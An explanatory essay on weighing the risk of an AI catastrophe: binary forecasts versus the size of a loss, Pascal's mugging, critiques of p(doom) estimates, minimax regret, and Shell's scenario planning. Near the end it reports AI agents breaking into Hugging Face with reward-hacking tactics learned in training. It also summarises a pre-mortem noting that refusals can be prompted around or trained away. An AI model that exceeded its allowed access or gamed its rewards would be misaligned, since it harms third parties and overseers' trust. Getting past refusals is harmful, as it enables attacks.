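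An insurer can make the opposite mistake. Suppose she correctly judges that a flood has a 1% chance each year, but assumes it would cost her 100 and charges a premium of 2. If the flood would actually cost 1,000, her average payout is 10 a year, so she loses an average of 8 a year and is heading for bankruptcy, even though she got the probability right.

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish yes-or-no events, which they call "binaries", from exposures whose size can vary. The extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that the great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million people.

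If losses follow a power law with tail index *a*, the average loss above some threshold is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the threshold. The average is twice the threshold if the tail index is 2, and almost eight times if it is 1.15. Someone who multiplies the probability of crossing the threshold by the loss at the threshold can therefore badly underestimate the expected loss, even if her probability is right.

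The LEAP experts' 2% covers every event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so it doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of very different sizes. A 2% chance of killing just over 800 million people amounts to about 16 million expected deaths, while a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 160 million. Two forecasters could both answer 2% and get the same score while disagreeing completely about how many people would die.

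Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about the value of probability forecasts. Taleb and colleagues say that skill at judging whether a threshold will be crossed provides no information about the loss beyond it. They ask whether refining the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% makes any practical difference. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that improving probability estimates and raising awareness of systemic risk complement each other. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

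Both examples are fair, because a move from 15% to 17% will rarely change which precautions are worth taking, while a move from 1% to 10% often will. But Taleb and colleagues overstate the point when they say "no information", because halving the probability halves the average loss if the shape of the tail stays the same and the average is finite.

### Precaution against everything

If the size of a possible disaster matters so much, a planner might ignore probabilities and forbid anything that could cause one. Tetlock and colleagues object that this would give a veto to anyone with a frightening enough story. People have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Taleb would limit precaution to risks that can multiply and spread through a whole system, and he accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous. But Tetlock and colleagues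 argue that a planner can identify the frivolous claims only by judging, at least tacitly, how probable they are.

Catching nearly every real threat also means raising many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues give an illustration, based roughly on forecasting tournaments, in which skilled forecasters who want to catch 99% of real threats must also raise the alarm over 90% of harmless ones. If 10 in every 1,000 suspected threats were real, they would catch nearly all ten but raise about 890 false alarms.

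A strict precautionary rule cannot guide a decision when both choices could lead to disaster. Continuing to build AI might cause a catastrophe, but so might stopping, if it lets a careless developer take the lead or delays a technology that would have contained a pandemic. The rule then forbids both. A defender could say that one danger is usually much more probable than the other, or that stopping is easier to reverse. These are good reasons for choosing, but using them requires comparing probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

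### Pascal's mugging

The expected-value argument has a different weakness. It seems to justify acting on any story, however unlikely, if the stakes are high enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue.

In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest. The mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, but Pascal still refuses because he thinks such a large repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal gives a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. So the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth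 one happy day. The expected gain is almost 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal was safe as long as the probability he gave the mugger's promise fell faster than the promised prize grew, much as an average stays finite when the tail index is above 1. He got into trouble by giving every promise the same probability, which let the mugger choose the prize afterwards. Giving larger promises sufficiently lower probabilities helps against muggers, but probability theory doesn't require a rational person's probabilities always to fall fast enough. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utility calculations, and they consider how far this would protect him.

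Some philosophers accept the mugger's logic, at least for moral value. They prefer a tiny chance of something good enough to a modest benefit that is certain, a view they call "fanaticism". One argument for it starts with a trade most people would accept, giving up a certain benefit for a 99% chance of one ten times as large. Each further trade cuts the remaining chance by 1% and multiplies the benefit by ten. After about 1,400 trades, the chance is below one in a million. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must either refuse one of the trades, though it looks as good as the earlier ones, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

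*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, calls the two main options timidity and recklessness, and describes versions of both for bad outcomes. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings can also depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which their choice cannot affect. Wilkinson finds fanaticism highly plausible by comparison. Others will think that an argument for handing over the wallet to Pascal's mugger must contain a mistake, even if they can't find it.

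### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The most direct way to avoid this conclusion is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this partly with the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of game adds 1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite. But half of all games pay only 2, and a player who paid a fortune for each game would very probably go broke.

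It is hard to decide where to put the cut-off and what to count as one possibility. Suppose a planner ignores anything with a probability below 1 in 1 million. She takes a 1 in 100,000 catastrophe seriously until somebody lists 20 equally likely ways it could happen. Each has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so she ignores them all. She could add together all the ways of reaching the same outcome, but she would then have to decide which outcomes count as the same.

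Ignoring small risks causes similar trouble when choices are repeated. If an employer ignores a one-in-2-million risk of killing someone each time he takes it, and does so a million times, he has about a 39% chance of killing at least one person.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a better reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that our evidence may be too coarse to tell them from zero. Whether to ignore a probability then depends on the quality of the evidence instead of a fixed threshold. Improbable disasters can still be important on this view, and better evidence could bring one back into consideration.

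### Where AI estimates fall

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are far too high to raise these puzzles. The LEAP experts' figure is 2% by 2050, and even the sceptics in Karger's study gave 0.1% by 2100. According to Zucker, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give about a 12% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050, although nobody would be left to reward them if they were right. He also lists individual estimates ranging from under 1% (Dean Ball) to nearly 99% (Yudkowsky).

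People routinely act on a chance of 1%. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, and choosing it is not obviously fanatical. If a safety measure cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people from 2% to 1.9%, it would save 800,000 lives on average. That is a strong case for the measure, and it doesn't rely on claims of magical powers or on trillions of future people.

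The case is very different if the probability is one in 30 million, a figure from one survey. Even if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be about 270 deaths. At $10 million a life, it would be worth paying up to about $2.7 billion to remove the risk completely. That is a serious safety budget, but far too little to justify halting a major technology. To justify a halt, a planner would probably have to count the people who might live over many future centuries. Her decision would then depend on multiplying an enormous number of lives by a tiny probability, and she would need to know whether that probability was one in 30 million or one in 30 billion.

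One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe can also be tiny, even when the chance that it happens is not. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. Someone who accepts the 2% risk but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the outcome has a one-in-50-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

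The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry replies that working on such causes is no stranger than voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but people don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison works if many people acting together could change the result, because their combined chance of success would not be tiny. A government that requires safety tests, or a group of developers that agrees to stop, might substantially reduce the 2%.

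## The view that the probabilities are too weak to guide policy

Every calculation so far has started from someone's estimate of a probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should stop accepting these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction cannot offer a sceptic any good reason to believe that figure.

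They object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, but not to the forecasts as research or to companies using them for their own decisions. The size of the estimate matters in government policy because even a 1% probability of catastrophe could justify a halt to AI development in a cost-benefit calculation.

When they republished the essay in autumn 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor said the estimates had not become more rigorous. Narayanan advises LEAP, the panel that produced the forecaster's 2%, and considers its work extremely valuable. He thinks useful quantitative models are possible for many questions about AI, but not for whether AI will end humanity.

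### Frequencies, theories and judgement

A forecaster can support a probability with past frequencies, with a theory, or with her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers, called the reference class, have had accidents. Choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

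A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Together these give a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has seen. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI, which assume that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help us predict whether people could control such an AI.

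The only remaining basis for the probabilities is judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a December 2024 survey of researchers found a similar spread, with a quarter putting the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and a quarter putting it at 25% or more.

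A forecaster's record is a poor substitute for an explanation of her estimate, because predicting elections well doesn't show that she can predict alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual scores barely penalise forecasters for overestimating the chance of very rare events.

*We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay from autumn 2026, describes the problem as confusing risk with uncertainty. Under risk, we know how often each outcome occurs, as in a lottery, while under uncertainty we have no past cases that would tell us. The essay accepts percentages for uncertain events as expressions of confidence, which is how the forecaster uses her 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask why anyone else should share her confidence.

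### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to that question is partly political. People cannot opt out of a law the way a gambler can ignore the odds on the Kentucky Derby. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release models openly, for instance, burdens the people who would have used those models. It owes them an explanation that only the forecaster can supply.

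Because restrictions limit freedom, the two authors put the burden of proof on those who propose them. They therefore discuss only why the estimates might be too high. For example, people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting it.

This is a good argument against a government that announces a probability and expects obedience. It is less convincing as an argument for letting developers carry on, because the people their technology might kill can ask for reasons too. Those people need not be satisfied with the answer that nobody can estimate the probability.

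Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* tells a story that supports both sides. In 1942, scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article concludes that people who warn of an AI catastrophe should give the public evidence of the same quality. But the scientists who did that calculation were helping to build the bomb, and they checked that it was safe without waiting for somebody else to prove the danger. AI developers have no comparable physics, so whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose the argument.

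### Two critics from autumn 2026

Harford is more interested in what people use the numbers for. He points out that people make predictions to help with decisions, but also to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford wants serious discussion of how to regulate AI, including how to stop it killing everyone. He suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures may be a way to avoid that discussion, and that attention to AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises.

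Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. These criticisms of how people use the estimates are fair, but they don't show that the estimates are too high.

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, object to the focus on extinction. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they want to see how an AI model would lead to a disaster. A 2025 RAND study concluded that nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions, but could not cause extinction because there are too few usable warheads. The study found it plausible, however, that AI could cause extinction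 by secretly producing huge quantities of greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. They would judge AI safety by plausible catastrophes, in which people misuse AI as a tool, and they expect the remedies to look familiar. The forecaster's 2% partly meets this standard because it covers the death of a tenth of humanity, not only extinction.

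They also think people read too much into how AI models behave in tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they used tactics learned in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. OpenAI had given them impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers compare such tests with flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face was not part of the test.

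### What numbers are good for

People who refuse to give a number usually use a word such as "negligible" or "distant" instead, which readers interpret very differently. A number at least shows where two people disagree, especially if they also give numbers for events that might come before a catastrophe.

Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance and a worried colleague gives it 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day, and the colleague gives it 80%. The probability of a catastrophe can't be smaller than the probability of the attack multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe given the attack. So if the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate can rise to at most 0.01% ÷ 1% = 1%, a hundredfold increase. The colleague's can rise to at most 10% ÷ 80% = 12.5%, a 1.25-fold increase, because she already expected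 the attack. If the attack never happens, that will count against her forecast. Comparing their forecasts on many such questions would show whose picture of AI progress is more accurate, but would provide only indirect evidence about extinction.

Numbers also make changes of opinion easy to follow. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. But wars are common enough to study, and anyone could check that forecast within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for such geopolitical questions, and they would also like more forecasts of AI's measurable effects, such as changes in employment.

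A different problem would remain even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated. As readers pointed out in comments on both Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and Hanania's article, a forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 1% with good regulation and 6% without it, and gives good regulation an 80% chance. Her overall estimate is

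0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

A government that took this 2% as a reason not to regulate would raise the risk to 6%. It needs to know how much regulation would reduce the risk, which here is five percentage points.

Uncertainty also counts against the critics' own predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether a good policy shouldn't also help if the risk turns out to be high. Their longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, like electricity. Weighing that argument also requires a probability that AI will be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome,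 but have not tried to say how likely it is.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen takes the argument from ignorance further in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He says that nobody could foresee what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for extinction because describing how a society might be destroyed is easier than describing how it holds together.

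The blogger Scott Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander's example is a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, where not knowing what it was going to do would not comfort anyone.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates. One is that things very rarely kill humanity. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a dozen or so human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped them out, which suggests a risk near 100%. So he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that past cases can't settle the matter, but he does not conclude that we should stop estimating.

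Another candidate is that extinction is only one possibility among a hundred, so it has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever somebody thought of another harmless reason for its visit. The last candidate is that we should assume a danger is absent until somebody proves it exists. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

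Alexander himself puts the risk of extinction at 33%. He says that somebody with no information about a statement should give it 50%, but this has the same problem as counting scenarios. Complete ignorance doesn't determine a probability, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The rule gives a 50% chance that the aliens will kill us, but if we treat killing us, helping us and ignoring us as equally likely, the chance is 33%.

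Cowen's best point, which none of the three candidates includes, is that there is no safe present to preserve. He thinks Americans have lived through an unusually stable period, with their country dominant and technology changing slowly, and that this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. Somebody who won't board a plane without knowing whether it can land safely can stay on the ground, but Cowen thinks we don't have that option. He hopes AI will help with other existential risks, and he would rather the United States built it than China. He also supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

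Cowen argues that a stable period is ending, not simply that uncertainty is safe. But its end doesn't make every way of leaving it equally dangerous, and governments may still be able to choose between faster and slower development. His agnosticism is also a stronger argument against detailed scenarios than against the general risk of extinction, because many individually unlikely scenarios can lead to extinction.

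### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. They mostly mean policies that build resilience, the ability to withstand a shock whatever its cause. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they propose resilience as an alternative to restricting which models companies may release.

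Pandemic preparedness is the clearest example. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report, from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. For most countries, adequate preparation would have cost $1 to $2 per person a year. At $2 per person, preparing the whole world would cost about $15 billion a year, while the pandemic would cause a loss of roughly $4.5 trillion. If preparation prevented the whole loss, it would be worth the money when the annual probability of such a pandemic was above about 0.3%, even without counting the deaths.

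This is the cost-loss rule again, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept its use for pandemics, which have happened often enough to study. They make a similar case for cybersecurity. Years ago, Narayanan was teaching students that cascading failures could take down most of the internet for a long time, and he and Kapoor think policymakers are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks. They see AI as making existing dangers worse, which brings their position surprisingly close to that of the people they criticise.

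But their test excludes some cheap precautions. The monitoring in the earlier example was worth buying if the probability of catastrophe was above about 0.33%. If its only use is to catch an AI that is escaping human control, it does no good when that risk is negligible, so it fails the test however little it costs. Someone who follows the likely path and insures against the rest would buy it.

### Choosing by regret

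Decision theorists have methods for choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed one of them, minimax regret, in 1951. An option's regret in a future is the gap between its result and the best result available in that future. The planner finds each option's largest regret across the possible futures and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

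Suppose that continuing AI development without safeguards yields 10 if all goes well and −100 in a catastrophe. Building safeguards reduces the gain to 8 but limits the loss to 40.

| Option | Result if all goes well | Result in a catastrophe | Regret if all goes well | Regret in a catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | −100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Build safeguards | 8 | −40 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

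A planner who minimises regret would choose safeguards by a wide margin, without having to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A planner who uses expected value needs that probability, *p*. Carrying on is worth 10 − 110*p* on average and safeguards are worth 8 − 48*p*, so safeguards are better when 62*p* > 2, or *p* is above about 3.2%. At the forecaster's 2%, carrying on is worth 7.8 and safeguards about 7.0, so she would carry on.

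The second planner's choice still implies a probability. With two options and two futures, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value with a 50% chance of each future. A sceptic who rejects the 2% estimate as baseless and uses minimax regret instead is therefore acting as though the probability were 50%.

The result also depends on which options she lists. Suppose she adds a halt to AI development, which prevents the catastrophe and yields −10 in either future. The halt's largest regret is 20, in the future where AI would have gone well anyway. In the future where catastrophe would otherwise happen, the best available result is now −10, so the largest regret rises to 30 for safeguards and 90 for carrying on. Minimax regret therefore favours the halt, whereas expected value would favour it only if the probability of catastrophe were above 37.5%. Narayanan and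 Kapoor would be unlikely to welcome this result, because they oppose restricting AI development.

Adding a future can reverse the choice in the other direction. If we drop the halt and add a future in which safeguards let a careless rival take the lead, carrying on might yield 10 there and safeguards −60. The largest regret for safeguards is then 70, so the choice becomes carrying on, whose largest regret is 60. That future belongs on the list only if it is plausible enough to take seriously, which is a judgement of probability. The planner makes the same kind of judgement when she leaves out an alien landing. The payoffs need defending too, because somebody had to decide that safeguards would prevent 60 of the 100 lost.

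### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a more elaborate method, robust decision making, for long-term planning in areas such as water supply. Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails badly, revise it to cope with them, and show policymakers what the revision would sacrifice elsewhere. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it is best in none of them. The model still has to include the important futures, which is difficult for a technology that nobody understands well.

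The advantage of working in this order is that the planner uses probabilities late, when a rough one may be enough. In the table with two options, she only needs to know whether the risk is above 3.2%, since safeguards are better whether it is 5% or 15%. The tournament's AI experts can't settle that, because the middle half of their estimates for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. But at least three quarters of their estimates were far below the 37.5% that would justify the halt. If she used their figures, she could reject the halt with some confidence and still not know whether to build the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would warn her that the experts might all share the same bias, in which case their agreement about the halt would tell her little.

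## The view that one should plan with scenarios

Scenario planning also tests a plan against several futures, but it needs only three or four written stories instead of a computer model. The planner doesn't have to decide how probable each story is, so the method appeals to people who distrust the forecaster's 2% estimate.

### From nuclear war to oil

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wanted military planners to think through how a nuclear war might start, unfold and end. They had no past nuclear exchange to study, so Kahn wrote imaginary ones and borrowed the film industry's word "scenario" for them. He later co-founded a think tank, the Hudson Institute, whose work interested the oil company Shell. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the Shell executive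 Ted Newland worked closely with the institute from 1968.

Shell's planning system then covered the next six years. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, writes that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". When Shell looked 15 years ahead, or to the year 2000, the results were alarming. Oil had been plentiful and buyers had set the terms, but spare capacity was about to run out and the world would depend on the Middle East for any extra supply. The Gulf states would have good reason to pump less, to make their one valuable resource last.

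Pierre Wack ran planning at Shell's French company. Shell's head of planning brought him to London to win the attention of senior executives, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). In 1971 the planning team gave the executives four scenarios, and their reaction was roughly "So what!" In one, existing trends continued. In the others, producing countries tripled the tax they took on each barrel, economic growth halved, or demand moved from oil to coal and nuclear power.

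Wack didn't blame them. They were used to uncertainty, and regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million looking for oil. But geologists gave them theories and comparable sites for judging a drilling project, while the scenarios only put numbers on what they already knew was uncertain.

The team studied what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink as pumping outpaced new discoveries. At that point, Iran would do better by raising prices than by producing more. Wack considers this change of policy largely "predetermined", his word for the consequences of events that have already happened, even though it looked like a free political choice. He compares it to a flood on the Ganges. Anyone who knows that heavy rain has fallen on the upper river can predict a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four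 days later.

The team also asked what would have to happen for oil to stay cheap and plentiful, as most managers expected. It would take several "miracles" at once, including an improbable rate of new discoveries and producers willing to use up their reserves to meet demand. This was probably more persuasive than another frightening story, because it made the managers' own forecast look unlikely.

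### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to some of Israel's supporters. By January 1974 the official price of Gulf crude was $11.65 a barrel, about four times its level before the war.

Shell had not predicted this price. According to Jefferson, a probabilistic forecast from January 1971 apparently did not allow for oil above $2.75 by 1975. The scenarios of January 1973 came closer, but even the most extreme, "Energy Crisis", went no higher than $6.15. Jefferson says he had privately told Shell's chairman that his guess was $10 to $12, which was closer than anything in the scenario books. He told this story almost fifty years later, so some caution is warranted.

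The scenarios got the kind of change right. Three of the January 1973 scenarios included a sudden break in the price and availability of oil before 1980. In May the planners issued a paper with a single scenario, which they admitted was "an extreme assumption" but urged governments to consider. Shell's chairman had already discussed some of the scenario work with the British prime minister in late 1971.

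It is harder to say what managers changed as a result. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. This makes sense, since a refinery built for steadily growing demand would lose money if expensive oil stopped the growth. But Shell is estimating the value of its own method, and the estimate depends on a guess about what the company would otherwise have built.

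The timing also limits how much the scenarios could have achieved before the war. Shell used them only experimentally in 1971, extended them to its central offices and some large national companies in 1972, and recommended them to the whole group in 1973, and refineries take years to plan and build. More likely, the scenarios helped Shell's managers see sooner than their competitors that growth would not return to its old rate, and cut investment accordingly.

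The same scenarios led to a bad investment. In 1973 Shell bought half of the nuclear company Gulf General Atomic, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. Jefferson traces the purchase to the 1971 scenario work, and the former head of planning recalled that the team's work "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought out Shell's share in 1981. The investment would have been profitable only if something like the fourth of the 1971 stories had come true. Shell had used the scenarios to choose one future to bet on, although they were meant for testing plans against several.

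Jefferson's best example of a useful scenario is a less famous one from 1975, when Shell's chemicals business saw encouraging sales and was considering a major expansion. He persuaded its planners that customers were only refilling their warehouses, and the medium-term scenarios, which projected years of turbulence, supported his case.

The popular story gives the method much more credit. The magazine strategy+business lists the price shock of 1979, the oil market's collapse in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union among the events that scenarios alerted Shell's directors to. A company that writes many scenarios over several decades will describe some events before they happen, and people remember those. We also can't compare Shell with an identical company that went through 1973 without scenarios, and a company willing to hire Wack may have been unusually open-minded anyway.

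Defenders of the method reply that it shouldn't be judged by its predictions. In a video on Shell's website, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says scenario planning is about how people make decisions now, though it is tempting to think it is about the future. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* explains that Wack wanted to change managers' "mental models", their assumptions about how the world works. The reply is fair, but it makes the method harder to check than a forecast, which we can at least compare with what happened.

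### The steps

Suppose the forecaster has to advise her government on whether to build an inspectorate for advanced AI models or wait until there is an accident and then legislate. With scenarios, she would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Question.** She starts with the decision and a period, here the next five years. "What is the future of AI?" would produce interesting stories that didn't help anyone choose.
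2. **Driving forces.** She lists what could shape the answer, such as the supply of computing power, competition between developers, public opinion and relations between governments.
3. **What is already determined.** Stephen Casper, the co-author of the Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that models anyone can download stay about six months behind the best closed ones. If he is right, dangerous abilities in today's closed models are like rain on the upper Ganges, and they should appear in every story.
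4. **Critical uncertainties.** She picks the two unknowns that matter most to the decision. They might be whether AI progress is slow or fast, and whether small accidents come before large ones.
5. **Stories.** Two uncertainties with two answers each make four futures, and she writes a coherent account of each.
6. **Test.** She works out how each plan would do in each future, and revises the plans that fail.
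7. **Signposts.** She chooses observable events that would show which future is unfolding, and decides who will look for them.

Her test might look like this:

| Future | Wait for an accident, then legislate | Build an inspectorate now |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, small accidents first | Works, at little cost | Works, but costs more than necessary |
| Fast progress, small accidents first | The law probably comes too late | Works if inspectors can keep up |
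| Slow progress, no small accidents | Nothing prompts a law before the disaster | Works if inspectors find hidden faults |
| Fast progress, no small accidents | Fails | May fail, but has a better chance |

Waiting is the best plan in the first future and a poor one in the other three. It could still be the right choice if the first future is far more probable than the rest. But she now knows that waiting works well only if progress is slow and accidents happen early, and she can ask her government whether it expects both.

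### Where a catastrophe fits

None of the four stories has to end in catastrophe, so the forecaster must decide how to include the 2% chance she gives it. She could write catastrophe as a fifth story. The UK Government Office for Science did something similar in 2023, when it published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They ranged from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", and came with no probabilities that a minister could use to decide which deserved more attention.

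This doesn't fit well with how scenario planners usually work. Peter Schwartz, who wrote a popular guide to the method, recommends stories of roughly equal probability, and planners tend to avoid extremely pessimistic ones. A planner who followed that advice strictly would leave out a 2% catastrophe. If she instead included it as one of four equally weighted stories, she would be treating it as having a 25% chance. In the earlier invented example, halting AI development was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above about 22%, so she would conclude that a halt was justified only because she had written four stories.

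A second possibility is a "wild card", an improbable event that the planner adds to each story to see whether her plan would still work. In the slow future with small accidents, for example, she might suppose that thieves steal a powerful model and publish it. The wild card doesn't draw attention away from the main stories, but people can easily treat it as entertainment and then ignore it.

In a pre-mortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts that might seem disloyal in an ordinary meeting. It also avoids arguments about probability, because everyone has agreed for the moment to assume that the plan failed.

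In October 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard published the pre-mortem that Casper co-wrote. It assumes that a terrorist attack involving AI has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or done more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds similar to those in some laws on advanced AI. Working backwards, the researchers concluded that the attackers would probably have used either a poorly protected closed model or one that anyone could download. With a closed model, they would have to find prompts that got around its refusals. With a downloadable one, they could train away the refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, or use one of the 15,000 or so models on Hugging Face from which others have already removed them.

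Casper hopes the work will help prevent such an attack or, failing that, help people discuss it sensibly afterwards and prevent a second. He thinks "something's eventually going to happen", so his pre-mortem is about an event he considers likely. That event would have to be millions of times deadlier to count as a catastrophe in the forecaster's sense. The pre-mortem is still useful to her, because a government that can detect dangerous requests to AI models has a better chance of stopping attacks of any size. But she can't learn from it how an attack that kills 50 people might become one that kills 800 million.

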